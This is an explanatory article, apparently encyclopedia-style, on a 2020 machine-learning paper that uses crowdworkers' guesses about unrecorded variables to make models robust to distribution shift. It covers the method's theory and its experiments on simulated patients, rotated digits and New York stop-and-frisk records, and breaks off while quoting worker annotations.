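# Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations (Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang, 2020)

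## Why can a model that was accurate in training fail when it is used?

*Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (2020), a machine-learning paper by Megha Srivastava, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Percy Liang, addresses a common kind of failure. A model predicts well on data like its training data, then does badly in a new setting because an unrecorded factor that affects the outcome has changed. In the paper's proposed method, crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) look at a training example with its correct answer and write down what else might explain that answer. Training then prepares the model for the changes that these guesses make plausible. The finished model needs no guesses when it is in use.

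The paper lists Srivastava's affiliation as Stanford University, where Liang and Hashimoto had advised Srivastava's master's degree. According to Srivastava's CV, Srivastava later pursued doctoral study at Stanford and did contract work for the AI company Anthropic.

### A correlation that holds only in some places

"Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations" uses the running example of a model that predicts heart disease. The model takes a set of features x, such as whether the patient is obese, and predicts a label y, which is whether the patient has the disease. Obesity is correlated with heart disease in the general population, so a model trained on that population learns to rely on it. If a drug rehabilitation facility with many former smokers then adopts the model, its predictions will be less reliable. Smokers are often underweight and have a high risk of heart disease,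 so the model rates thin patients as low risk when many of them are at high risk.

The link between obesity and disease is a spurious correlation here, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but can weaken or reverse elsewhere. The difference between the training population and the facility's patients is a distribution shift. Smoking is the unmeasured variable, written c, which affects the label but is missing from the data. Missing variables like this are common in medicine. Srivastava and colleagues point out that the law stops health insurers from collecting genetic information, privacy concerns keep ethnicity out of many records, and drug use often goes unobserved.

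Standard training gives no protection against this. Its name is empirical risk minimization (ERM), and it picks the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the N training examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

The loss ℓ measures how bad the prediction for an example is. A low average loss on past patients suggests that the model will do well on future patients only if both come from the same distribution. And since each patient counts equally in the average, a model can do very badly on a group that makes up 5% of the data and still have a low average loss.

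### Preparing for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the average with a worst case. The designer names a set 𝒫 of distributions that the model might meet, and training solves

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; (x, y))]$$

The inner part (sup, in effect a maximum) finds the distribution in the set on which a given model's expected loss is highest. The outer part picks the model for which this highest loss is lowest. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, describe this as a game. An adversary puts extra weight on some training examples to make the loss as large as possible, and the learner chooses the model that keeps this largest loss as small as possible.

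The choice of 𝒫 matters because a set that is too small leaves out the shift that actually happens, while no model does well on all of a set that is too large. Some methods avoid this choice by requiring examples from the new setting or a list of the possible shifts, but a designer often has neither.

One way to manage without them is to protect every subgroup above a certain size. Formally, a distribution Q₀ belongs to the set if the training data are a mixture of Q₀ and something else:

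$$p_{\text{train}}(x,y) = \alpha^* Q_0(x,y) + (1-\alpha^*)\, Q_1(x,y), \qquad \alpha^* > \alpha$$

Here α* is the share of the training data that resembles the test population, and α is the smallest share that training will protect. If former smokers make up 10% of the training patients and α is 5%, the set includes a population of only former smokers. The designer does not need to know that smoking matters or that the group exists.

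Three of the people behind this line of work had already shown why that is attractive. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, a paper with Liang as its last author, considered services such as speech recognizers, whose makers retrain them on data from their own users. The users fall into groups, for instance by accent, but the company knows neither who belongs to which group nor how many groups there are. People whom the system serves badly tend to leave. From one round to the next, the expected number of users in group k changes as

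$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(\mathcal{R}_k) + b_k$$

where $\mathcal{R}_k$ is the group's expected loss, ν is the fraction of users who stay at that level of loss, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. A group that gets worse service shrinks, supplies less data, and gets worse service again after the next retraining. Under ERM this can happen even from a fair start. In one simulation two groups began with equal numbers and similar, high accuracy. Chance fluctuations cost one group a few users, ERM shifted towards the other, and after 500 rounds the data contained almost nothing from the loser.

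Their remedy was DRO over all distributions within a certain distance of the training data, measured by the chi-squared divergence, which reflects how unevenly the data must be reweighted to turn one distribution into the other. Their main result is that if group k makes up a share $\alpha_k$ of the population, and the radius of the set is $(1/\alpha_k - 1)^2$, then the worst-case loss over the set is at least as high as the group's own loss. Minimizing the worst-case loss therefore limits the loss of every group above a minimum size, without needing group labels. The radius grows fast as the groups get smaller, from 16 for a group of 20% to 81 for a group of 10%. Hashimoto and colleagues also proved that if the worst-case loss stays low enough in each round, no group's share falls below the minimum, though they concede that this condition is hard to verify in practice.

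The researchers tested the method on an autocomplete keyboard. Crowdworkers retyped tweets, some in African-American English and some in Standard American English, and reported how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using the system. The researchers then used these answers to simulate many rounds, because a live test would have been too expensive. Among workers assigned the African-American English tweets, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, while the other group did slightly worse. The workers' comments suggest that they cared more about completing slang than common words, so their satisfaction measured something slightly different from the training loss.

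### When the worst group is a pile of mistakes

The guarantee is an upper bound that can be far too high, because the set contains every subgroup of sufficient size, including subgroups that don't correspond to anything in the world. For example, the adversary can group together the examples that the model got wrong.

Suppose that training minimizes the error rate on the worst possible subgroup containing at least 20% of the data, where each answer has a zero-one loss of 1 if wrong and 0 if right. If a model errs on 10% of the training data, its worst subgroup consists of all its errors and an equal number of correct answers, so the error rate there is 50%. For a model that errs on 8%, the worst subgroup has an error rate of 40%. The second model counts as more robust, even if all its errors fall on smokers while those of the first are scattered evenly over the population. In general, if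 α is the minimum subgroup size as a fraction of the data, a model with error rate e has a worst-case error of e/α, up to a limit of 100%. The model with the lowest average error therefore also has the lowest worst-case error, and ERM would have chosen the same model.

Hu and colleagues proved that, under the zero-one loss, distributionally robust optimization (DRO) and empirical risk minimization (ERM) rank models in the same order as long as the worst-case error is below 100%. Their proof covers sets that contain all distributions within a given f-divergence (such as the chi-squared divergence) of the training data.

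In practice, classifiers are trained on smooth substitutes for the zero-one loss, such as the logistic loss, because the zero-one loss changes in jumps. This does not fix DRO for classification. For two-class problems, Hu and colleagues showed that a stationary point of DRO, where small changes to the parameters bring no first-order improvement, is also a stationary point of ordinary ERM with a steeper loss that penalizes large errors more heavily. The resulting classifier is more sensitive to outliers and is still fitted to the training distribution. They attribute this to the losses used in classification and the breadth of the set of distributions DRO considers, and they propose making assumptions about the structure of the shift.

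Hashimoto and colleagues knew of this result and accepted much of it. Their bound is tight when everyone within a group has about the same loss, but it is loose when a group with a low average loss contains a few people with very high losses. In their example of the tight case, the model must place a single point between two groups, one of which makes up only 10% of the data. ERM puts the point on the majority, while DRO puts it close to the midpoint. But they called the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans or admissions, because the groups it protects may differ from the demographic groups that have suffered discrimination. They also left open how to tell a neglected minority from a cluster of corrupted examples, since both have high loss.

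### Letting only the inputs change

The obvious repair is to limit what the adversary may do. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs can change but the relation of label to input cannot:

$$p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$$

The facility may have more thin patients than the general population, but a thin patient there must be as likely to have heart disease as a thin patient anywhere. The adversary can still choose which kinds of patient to emphasize, but it must include the sick and the healthy of each kind in their usual proportions, so it can no longer pick out the patients the model gets wrong. The assumption also makes the best possible rule for predicting y from x the same in every population, so in principle one model can be best both on average and in the worst case.

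Real models are seldom flexible enough to reach that rule, so the choice of set still matters. *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, a 2019 manuscript by Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, develops DRO for shifts in x alone. Its example fits a straight line through the origin to V-shaped data. The right arm has 85% of the points and heavy noise, while the left arm has the other 15% and no noise. ERM fits the right arm and has an average loss of 1 on the left, against about 0.8 on the right. DRO over all subgroups puts its weight on the points with the largest losses, which tend to be noisy points on the right. DRO restricted to shifts in x weights each value of x by its expected loss, which a few noisy points do not change. It is the only one of the three methods to find a line that works for both arms.

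### The variable nobody recorded

Covariate shift rules out too much, however, and the heart-disease example is a case that it rules out. Thin patients at the facility are *not* as likely to be healthy as thin patients elsewhere, because more of them have smoked. The rate of disease among patients with features x is an average over the values of c:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(y \mid x, c)\, p(c \mid x)$$

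If the share of smokers among thin patients changes, the left-hand side changes too, even though smoking harms each person as much as before.

| | Disease rate, non-smokers | Disease rate, smokers | General population: share who smoke | General population: disease rate | Facility: share who smoke | Facility: disease rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin patients | 5% | 30% | 10% | 7.5% | 90% | 27.5% |
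| Obese patients | 15% | 35% | 5% | 16% | 30% | 21% |

In the general population, obese patients have about twice the disease rate of thin patients, but at the facility thin patients have the higher rate. The rate for each combination of obesity and smoking is the same in both places, and obesity raises the risk for smokers and non-smokers alike. A model trained on one population using only obesity will rank obese and thin patients correctly there but in the wrong order in the other. Economists call this omitted variable bias.

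Duchi and colleagues recognized that their assumption could be too optimistic. They note that in predictions of whether offenders will commit another crime, income and location may affect the outcome and vary between racial groups but be missing from the data. They extended their method with upper bounds on the worst-case loss that allow for such variables, but how tight the bounds are depends on how strongly the missing variable affects the expected loss. The method represents a missing variable, whether smoking, income or location, only by an assumed effect size, and doesn't use any knowledge of what the variable might be.

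Srivastava and colleagues start from that gap. They replace covariate shift with a weaker assumption, that the relation of label to input stays fixed once the unmeasured variable is taken into account:

$$p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x, c) = p_{\text{test}}(y \mid x, c)$$

In the table, this assumption means that the four rates for smokers and non-smokers stay the same everywhere, while the shares of patients who smoke may change. The adversary can add smokers to the facility but cannot make smoking harmless. A model trained against such an adversary still sees only x, so it cannot be right about thin patients in both places. It can put less weight on obesity and more on any other features whose link to heart disease holds when the number of smokers changes. This may reduce accuracy on the original patients, because under this assumption no single rule is best in every population.

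How much the assumption rules out depends on what c contains. If c is empty, the assumption is covariate shift again. If c contained enough to determine the label, the adversary could again sort patients by whether the model had got them wrong. The useful cases lie in between, but Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang acknowledge that the definition neither guarantees that a suitable c exists nor provides a way to find one. Even with a suitable c in mind, such as smoking, the training data do not record who smokes. Their method, UV-DRO, therefore uses crowdworkers' guesses in place of c during training and applies DRO to guard against shifts in the features and the guessed variables together.

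## How does the method turn people's guesses into a more robust model?

In UV-DRO, crowdworkers first guess what besides the features x might explain each training example's label y. These guesses are the annotations, c̄. The data (x, c̄, y) then define a set of populations the model might be used on, where the mix of features and annotations differs from that in the training data. Finally, UV-DRO trains a model to predict y from x alone, aiming for low loss in every population in the set.

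### Why the workers see the answer

Workers see the label, even though the model will have to predict it, because it carries information about the missing variable. Among 1,000 thin patients from the general population in the heart-disease table, 100 smoke and 30 of those smokers have heart disease, while 900 do not smoke and 45 of them have it. Smokers make up 40% of the sick patients (30 of 75) but only about 8% of the healthy ones (70 of 925). Workers who knew these odds and saw the label would write "smoker" at those two rates. The patients they marked would have a disease rate of 30%, as real smokers do, so training could prepare the model for a population with more smokers.

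Workers who saw only that a patient was thin would write "smoker" for 10% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. The marked patients would have a disease rate of 7.5%, the same as everyone else, so a population with more of them would be no harder to predict. A guess drawn from p(c | x) is independent of y once x is known. A guess drawn from p(c | x, y), by contrast, completes the joint distribution of all three variables:

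$$p_{\text{train}}(x,c,y) = p_{\text{train}}(x,y)\; p(c \mid x,y)$$

The guesses don't have to be right about individual patients. The model never takes c as an input, so it doesn't matter which 30 of the 75 sick patients the workers mark, as long as all 75 have the same features. Annotation stops after training because a new patient has no label yet, so workers would have to guess from x alone, and their guess would give the model no information beyond x.

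Statisticians face the same problem when they fill in missing data, which they call imputation. *The 'Why' behind including 'Y' in your imputation model* (D'Agostino McGowan, Lotspeich and Hepler, 2023) gives an example where an outcome rises by 2 for each unit of a variable, and 37.5% of that variable's values are missing. Filling the gaps with random draws that ignore the outcome gives a slope of 1.4, while draws that take it into account give the correct slope of 2. In the simulations in *Addressing Missing Exposures in Causal Inference* (2026), leaving out the outcome made the estimated effect 46% to 68% too low, and including it removed nearly all of the bias.

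However, the advice reverses if each gap is filled with a single best prediction instead of a random draw. D'Agostino McGowan and colleagues show that the slope is then correct if the predictions leave out the outcome and too steep, at about 2.1, if they use it. This matters for UV-DRO because Srivastava and colleagues treat the answers as noisy samples from p(c | x, y), but people asked for an explanation may well give the likeliest one every time. If they marked all 75 sick patients as smokers and none of the healthy ones, "smoker" would mean the same as "sick", and the adversary could change the disease rate at will. A statistician doing imputation can also usually learn from the cases where the value is known, while UV-DRO has only what the workers know about the world.

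### Which variables will do

The method works only if the relation between input and label stays fixed once c is taken into account. Proposition 1 of the paper restates this condition using a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The graph includes an extra variable z, which records whether a patient belongs to the training or test population. The condition holds whenever x and c together d-separate z from y, which means that knowing x and c blocks every path between z and y in the graph.

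In the heart-disease graph, smoking affects both the risk of disease and the chance that a patient is in the facility. This creates a path from z, the patient's location, through smoking to heart disease. Knowing whether a patient is obese does not block this path, so thin patients in the two locations can have different disease rates. Once we know whether a patient smokes, the path is blocked and location gives no further information about the disease.

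Adding more variables to c can be harmful because knowing a common effect of two variables can open a path between them, even though knowing a common cause blocks one. For example, among people admitted to hospital for either a heart or a lung problem, those with healthy lungs are especially likely to have a heart problem, even if the two problems are unrelated in the general population.

Srivastava and colleagues describe d-separation as necessary and sufficient, but their proposition shows only that it is sufficient. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) explains that necessity requires faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from a d-separation in the graph. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, gives an example where faithfulness fails. One variable raises another through an intermediate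 step and directly lowers it by the same amount, so the two are independent despite the open paths between them. Similarly, a choice of c that left a path open could satisfy the condition by coincidence.

The proposition is more useful for checking a proposed c than for finding one, because applying it requires knowing the graph. For a designer without a graph, it still suggests asking workers about causes of the label that may be more common in one place than another.

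### The objective and the obvious way to estimate it

UV-DRO protects every subgroup above a minimum size, where a subgroup is now a mix of features and unmeasured variables:

$$\mathcal{P}_{x,c}^{\alpha} = \{Q_0 : p_{\text{train}}(x,c) = \alpha^* Q_0(x,c) + (1-\alpha^*)\,Q_1(x,c) \text{ for some } Q_1 \text{ and } \alpha^* > \alpha\}$$

Training then solves

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{Q_0 \in \mathcal{P}_{x,c}^{\alpha}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim Q_0}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta;(x,y)) \mid x,c]\,\big]$$

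The inner expectation is the conditional risk, the average loss over everyone with the same x and c. The adversary can change how many thin smokers there are, but not their average loss.

A standard result in convex optimization turns the worst case into a minimum over a single number η:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \inf_{\eta} \; \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta;(x,y)) \mid x,c] - \eta)_+\big] + \eta$$

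The subscript + means that negative values count as zero. *DORO* (2021), a paper on making DRO less sensitive to outliers, notes that a formula of this form amounts to the expected loss on the worst α share of the data. Here the losses are conditional risks, so with α = 0.2 the formula gives their average over the fifth of the population made up of the kinds of patient for whom the model does worst.

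The conditional risk is hard to estimate because it is an average over many people with the same x and c, and in most datasets each combination occurs only once. The obvious estimate replaces the average with the single observed loss, but this removes c from the formula and leaves DRO over all subgroups, including the one made up of the model's mistakes. The estimate always errs on the pessimistic side. If two patients of the same kind have losses of 0 and 2 and the cutoff η is 1, their average loss does not exceed the cutoff, but their individual losses exceed it by 0 and 1, or 0.5 on average.

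Collecting several labels for each input would solve this. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020), a later version of the manuscript on shifts in x alone, proves that with n inputs and m labels for each, the estimate of the worst-case loss has an error of order 1/√n + 1/√m. Repeated labels are feasible when people assign them, as in rating how similar two words are, but not when the label is a patient's outcome, because each patient has only one.

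### Letting similar examples share their losses

UV-DRO uses similar examples instead of repeated labels. It assumes that the conditional risk changes smoothly, so that patients with similar features and annotations have similar expected losses. More exactly, the amount by which the conditional risk exceeds η, scaled to a root mean square of 1, may change by at most L per unit of distance (it is L-Lipschitz).

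This limits the adversary, whose weights must now be just as smooth. The weights on examples i and j may differ by at most L(‖x_i − x_j‖ + ‖c_i − c_j‖). If the adversary puts a heavy weight on one mistake, it must put nearly the same weight on similar examples that the model got right.

Writing this limit into the objective and taking the dual, a standard way to turn a maximization into a minimization, gives a quantity that a computer can calculate from n examples:

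$$\inf_{B \ge 0,\; \eta \ge 0} \; \frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\ell_i - \sum_{j=1}^{n}(B_{ij}-B_{ji}) - \eta\Big)_+^2\right)^{1/2} + \frac{L}{n}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n}\big(\|x_i-x_j\| + \|c_i-c_j\|\big)B_{ij}\right] + \eta$$

Here ℓ_i is the model's loss on example i. B is a table of non-negative numbers called a transport matrix, and B_ij is the amount of loss moved from example i to example j. After the transfers, the loss on example i is its original loss, minus the amount moved to other examples, plus the amount moved from them. η is a cutoff, and only the part of a loss above it counts. The second sum adds a penalty for each transfer in proportion to the distance between the two examples, and L sets the size of the penalty.

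Training minimizes over the model, η and B together, so losses move between examples wherever this lowers the total. A high loss among low ones can spread to its neighbours with little penalty and fall below the cutoff. When a whole neighbourhood has high losses, they can only move to distant examples, and the penalty for that is larger than the reduction it brings. Training can then reduce those losses only by changing the model.

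L determines how much of this sharing occurs. With L = 0, moving losses carries no penalty, so every example ends up with the average loss and the method becomes ERM. As L grows without limit, no losses move and the method becomes DRO over all subgroups. The squares come from replacing the original objective with an upper bound that is easier to estimate, and they make the method more conservative. The estimator is a special case of one that Duchi and colleagues developed for shifts in x, with the distance between annotations added. The main text of the UV-DRO paper puts the factor 1/α before the first term only, while the derivation in the appendix puts it before both, but this changes only the scale of L.

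In a made-up example, ten images of digits have the annotations and losses below, and α is 0.2. For simplicity, the example replaces each image's loss with the average loss for its annotation, then takes a plain average over the worst fifth, without the squares.

| Annotation | Number of images | Losses before averaging | Loss of each image after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rotated" | 2 | 2.0 and 2.0 | 2.0 |
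| "Not transformed" | 8 | 3.0 once, 0.2 seven times | 0.55 |

Before averaging, the worst fifth consists of the image with a loss of 3.0 and one of the rotated images, and their average loss is 2.5. The loss of 3.0 is an accident, perhaps due to a badly written digit, and isn't typical of untransformed images. Yet it makes up more than half of the loss that training would reduce. Averaging the losses of the eight untransformed images raises the other seven by 0.35 each, so all eight end up at 0.55. The worst fifth is now the two rotated images, with an average loss of 2.0, so training concentrates on rotation. In the actual method, the losses are only partly shared, because the method penalizes every transfer and the images also differ in their pixels.

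### From sentences to distances

The formula requires a distance between any two annotations, and the annotations are sentences. Srivastava and colleagues recruited workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk and let them answer in their own words. In an experiment with handwritten digits, workers saw an image and its correct digit and answered the question "What transformation do you think happened to the image?" without a list of possible transformations. In another, they read a description of a police stop, including whether it ended in an arrest, and wrote which factors they thought had led to that outcome. Free text allows workers to mention variables the designer never thought of, but two people may describe the same thing in different words.

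To compare the answers, the researchers used Sent2Vec, which converts a sentence into a vector, or list of numbers. *Unsupervised Learning of Sentence Embeddings using Compositional n-Gram Features* (Pagliardini, Gupta and Jaggi, 2017) introduced the program, which learns vectors for words and short phrases by predicting a missing word from the rest of its sentence. A sentence's vector is the average of the vectors for its words and phrases. Sent2Vec's creators tested whether sentences that people rate as similar also have vectors pointing in similar directions. UV-DRO relies on that property when it compares answers by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. Averaging handles negation poorly, since "it was rotated" and "it was not rotated" share most of their words, but a learned vector for the phrase "not rotated" may help to separate them.

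The researchers reduced the noise in two further ways. They had each worker annotate many examples, because someone who writes "turn" where others write "rotate" will probably do so throughout. They also collected more than one annotation for each example and averaged the distances over two of them.

### How wrong can the guesses be?

A digit's rotation is an angle, while its annotation is a sentence, so it makes no sense to ask how far apart the two are. Proposition 2 gets around this with two maps. The map f turns values of the true variable into annotations, and g turns annotations back into values. K_f and K_g are the largest factors by which the maps stretch distances. If no loss exceeds M, and θ̄* is the best model according to the annotations, then

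$$R_L(\bar\theta^*) - \inf_\theta R_L(\theta) \;\le\; (K_f K_g - 1)\,\inf_\theta R_L(\theta) + \frac{LM}{\alpha}\,(A_f K_g + A_g)$$

R_L is the smoothed worst-case loss computed with the true variable, so the left-hand side is the extra loss from using guesses instead. The proof bounds the loss under the annotations by the loss under the true variable, and vice versa, then combines the two bounds. Each bound adds its own stretching and noise.

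The term with K_f K_g accounts for distortion. It is small if images whose rotations differ slightly get similar descriptions and images whose rotations differ a lot get dissimilar ones. If K_f K_g were 1.2, this term would be 20% of the best achievable worst-case loss. A_f and A_g measure noise, such as answers that correspond to no rotation. Both are average Wasserstein distances. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average movement needed to turn one into the other. A_f is the average distance between the actual annotations and those that f would produce from the true values, and A_g is the average distance between the true values and those that g recovers from the annotations.

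The bound implies that workers do not have to name the true variable, as long as their answers map smoothly onto it. If smokers in some dataset mostly worked night shifts and non-smokers did not, "works nights" would be as useful an answer as "smokes". The answers must still contain enough information to recover the variable, because otherwise no map g makes A_g small.

The bound is useful only when the noise is small. With L = 1, α = 0.2, K_g = 1 and A_f = A_g = 0.01, the noise term is (M/0.2) × 0.02 = 0.1M, a tenth of the largest possible loss. With A_f = A_g = 0.1, it equals M, and the bound is useless because no model's loss can exceed M. Halving α to protect smaller groups doubles the noise term. A designer cannot calculate the bound for a real dataset, because K_f, K_g, A_f and A_g depend on the unrecorded variable. The bound gives a reason to expect that good annotations will help,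 but it does not show that UV-DRO will beat ERM on any particular task.

### What the method costs

The expense of annotation limited Srivastava and colleagues to training on 4,000 images and 2,000 police stops. Computation also limits the size of the dataset because B has an entry for every pair of examples, which means 16 million entries for 4,000 images and a trillion for a million images. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, as in linear and logistic regression, the whole problem is convex and gradient descent can find the best solution, but this isn't guaranteed for deep neural networks. The designer also has to choose α and L, usually by trying several values on held-out data.

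UV-DRO may need much more data than ERM or DRO over all subgroups. For those two methods, the estimation error shrinks at worst like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. For UV-DRO the guaranteed rate is about n^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions of the input and the annotation combined. At that rate, with d = 10, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as much data. An image or a sentence vector has hundreds of dimensions, which makes the guarantee almost useless. The rate is so slow because in high dimensions few examples have close neighbours with which to share their losses.

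Duchi and colleagues consider this rate too pessimistic for their version of the estimator. They prove that the error from *underestimating* the worst-case loss shrinks faster, at order n^(−1/4) in any number of dimensions. They suspect this is why their method works better in practice than the general rate implies. In their simulations with 50 dimensions, the method converged slowly, but with more than 1,000 examples it had a lower loss on the worst 5% of the population than either ERM or DRO over all subgroups. It also beat DRO over all subgroups for values of L spanning several orders of magnitude.

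## What did the three experiments show?

Srivastava and colleagues tested UV-DRO on simulated patients, altered images of handwritten digits, and records of police stops in New York. In each experiment, the training data differed from the test data in a variable that was not among the model's inputs. The simulation used no crowdworkers. In the other two experiments, UV-DRO with crowdworkers' annotations was more accurate than ERM, by 5 percentage points on the digits and 1.5 points on the police stops.

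### Patients who lie

Teenagers are more likely than adults to lie to doctors about sexual activity, which makes it harder to prescribe drugs that can harm a fetus, such as the acne drug Accutane. The simulation has 1,000 patients. A linear regression predicts pregnancy, y, from the symptoms a patient reports, x₁, and a clinical measurement, x₂:

$$x_1 = c\,y, \qquad x_2 = y + \varepsilon$$

The unmeasured variable c is 1 for a patient who tells the truth and −1 for one who lies. To keep the regression simple, y is a number from a normal distribution around zero instead of a yes or no, and a patient who lies reports it with the opposite sign. Lying doesn't affect the clinical measurement, but the noise ε makes it imprecise.

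If a share q of the patients lie, the best line for predicting y from x₁ alone has the slope

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[x_1 y]}{\mathbb{E}[x_1^2]} = \mathbb{E}[c] = 1 - 2q$$

The researchers varied q, the share of patients who lie, from 5% to 80% in training and always tested on a population in which 80% lie. The slope is 0.9 when q is 5% and −0.6 when q is 80%. A model trained at low q learns to rely on self-reports, which are usually the opposite of the truth in the test population.

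The paper graphs the resulting errors, but its formulas are enough to calculate what they would be for a large sample. The table assumes that y has a variance of 2 and ε a variance of 4.

| Model | Mean squared error when 5% lie | Mean squared error when 80% lie |
|---|---|---|
| ERM on both features, trained when 5% lie | 0.35 | 4.85 |
| Clinical measurement only | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Zero for every patient | 2.00 | 2.00 |

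On the test population, the ERM model does much worse than a model that always predicts zero. A model that relies on the clinical measurement avoids this, but its error on the original patients is almost four times that of ERM.

UV-DRO moved weight from the self-report to the clinical measurement, and its test loss was lower than ERM's for a wide range of training populations. The advantage disappeared when the researchers drew c without using the label. The label is decisive in this simulation because comparing it with the self-report reveals who lied.

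That also makes the simulation a weak test of the method's main idea. Since x and c together determine y, all patients with the same x and c have the same loss, so averaging over them changes nothing. Apart from the smoothness limit, the adversary therefore has as much freedom as in DRO over all subgroups. The researchers compared UV-DRO here only with ERM and with the version that lacked the label, so the simulation gives no evidence that UV-DRO improves on older forms of DRO.

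### Rotated digits

The second experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The researchers turned some of the 4,000 training images and all of the test images upside down. The model was a logistic regression, which learns one weight per pixel for each of the ten digits.

Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang first ran an oracle version, in which UV-DRO received the true rotation of each training image. When only 5% of the training images were upside down, UV-DRO was 15 points more accurate than ERM, DRO over all subgroups and DRO over shifts in x alone. It remained substantially more accurate until upside-down images made up 60% of the training data.

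The result at 5% is surprising at first, because the researchers set α to 0.2, which should protect only subgroups larger than 20% of the data. The estimator's squared terms probably explain this. Without the smoothness limit, these terms would let the adversary put all its weight on as little as α² of the data, or 4%.

For the crowdsourced version, the researchers turned 10% of the training images upside down, hid part of another 10%, and left the rest alone. The workers identified the transformations even without a list of possible ones, in answers like "rotated 180 degrees" and "cut off at the bottom half". The distances between their answers closely matched the true transformations, except for the digit 8, which looks much the same upside down.

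| Training method | Accuracy on upside-down digits |
|---|---|
| ERM | 43% |
| DRO over all subgroups, or over shifts in x | 41–43% |
| UV-DRO with shuffled annotations | 42% |
| UV-DRO with the workers' annotations | 48% |
| UV-DRO with the true transformations (oracle) | 52% |

The workers' answers gained 5 of the 9 points that the true variable would have gained. The run with shuffled annotations is the most useful control in the paper, because UV-DRO differed from ERM not only in using annotations but also in having a stronger penalty on large weights (50 against 25). The shuffled run kept UV-DRO's loss function and penalty but gave each image another image's annotation, and the gain disappeared. The researchers also shuffled between 0% and 75% of the annotations, and accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the shuffled share rose (R² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit).

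Even so, the best model with annotations misclassified more than half of the test images, partly because logistic regression has to fit upright and upside-down 7s with a single set of weights. A more flexible model could learn both shapes, because a 7 is visibly different upside down. For most digits, the image shows the "unmeasured" variable, which is whether the digit is upside down. This makes the workers' task much easier than guessing whether a patient smokes.

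The exceptions are 6 and 9. If the two digits are equally common, an intact training image that looks like a 9 is eight times as likely to be an upright 9 as an upside-down 6. ERM should therefore predict "9", but in the test set every such image is a 6. A model that predicts "6" does better on the test but misclassifies upright 9s. The paper reports accuracy only on upside-down digits, so we can't tell how much accuracy UV-DRO lost on upright ones, though it probably lost some.

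### Police stops in two boroughs

The third experiment used real data and a real difference between places. Under New York's stop-and-frisk policy, police officers stop and question people they suspect of a crime, and sometimes search them. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal judge, Scheindlin, held that the city had violated the constitutional rights of the people its officers stopped. According to the opinion, officers made 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012, over 80% of them of Black or Hispanic people.

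Officers are supposed to fill in a form after each stop, ticking boxes for their reasons, such as "furtive movements". The researchers took the records for 2003 to 2014 from the New York Civil Liberties Union's *Stop-and-Frisk Data*. The model predicted whether a stop ended in an arrest from 26 of the officers' observations, according to the paper's appendix (the main text gives 27). The unmeasured variable was the borough. The training set had 2,000 stops, most of them from Manhattan in the main comparison, and the test set had only stops from Brooklyn.

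When UV-DRO received the true borough, it was just under 4 points more accurate than ERM for most mixes of the two boroughs. The older forms of DRO did worse than ERM. In the crowdsourced run, where 20% of the training stops came from Brooklyn, ERM scored 60.5% and UV-DRO 62%. As before, shuffling the annotations removed the gain, and accuracy fell steadily as the researchers shuffled more of them (R² = 0.91).

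The abstract gives improvements of 5–10% for digits and 1.5–5% for police stops. In both ranges, only the lower figure comes from crowdworkers' annotations. The higher figure comes from runs in which the method was given the true variable, which a designer would not have in practice. Even with the true variable, the gain on police stops was below 5 points in most settings.

According to Scheindlin, only 6% of stops led to an arrest, so a model that always predicted "no arrest" would be right about 94% of the time. Since the accuracy was only about 60%, the experiment must have used a sample with a far higher share of arrests, although the paper does not describe this step. If arrests made up half of the sample, guessing would score 50%. The 62% accuracy therefore doesn't show how well the model would do on ordinary police stops.

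Chance could account for a gain of 1.5 points. The paper does not mention error bars or repeated runs in its text or figure captions, and it does not give the number of stops in the test set. An accuracy of 60% would have a standard error of about 1.5 points with 1,000 test stops, as large as the gain, and 0.5 points with 10,000. Comparing two models on the same stops is somewhat more precise, but the training set adds uncertainty because it contained only about 400 stops from Brooklyn. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 5-point gain on digits.

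The paper also does not specify whether the researchers tuned the settings on held-out data that resembled the training population or the test population. If the data resembled the test population, the tuning used information that a designer preparing for an unknown shift wouldn't have. The paper reports no results for a model trained only on Brooklyn stops. Those results would show how much of the error comes from the change of borough and how much comes from arrests being hard to predict anywhere.

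### What the workers' answers contained

Workers read descriptions that gave the person's race and gender and the officer's observations. They answered the question "What factors do you think led to the individual being stopped", followed by "and arrested" or "and not arrested". In one description, police arrested a white man after seeing him late at night in a high-crime area, apparently acting as a lookout and involved in drug activity. A worker wrote "he was involved with drug dealing." In another, police stopped but did not arrest a Black man who fit the description of a suspect and had been reported as suspicious. One worker's explanation was "because the person reporting him was racist".

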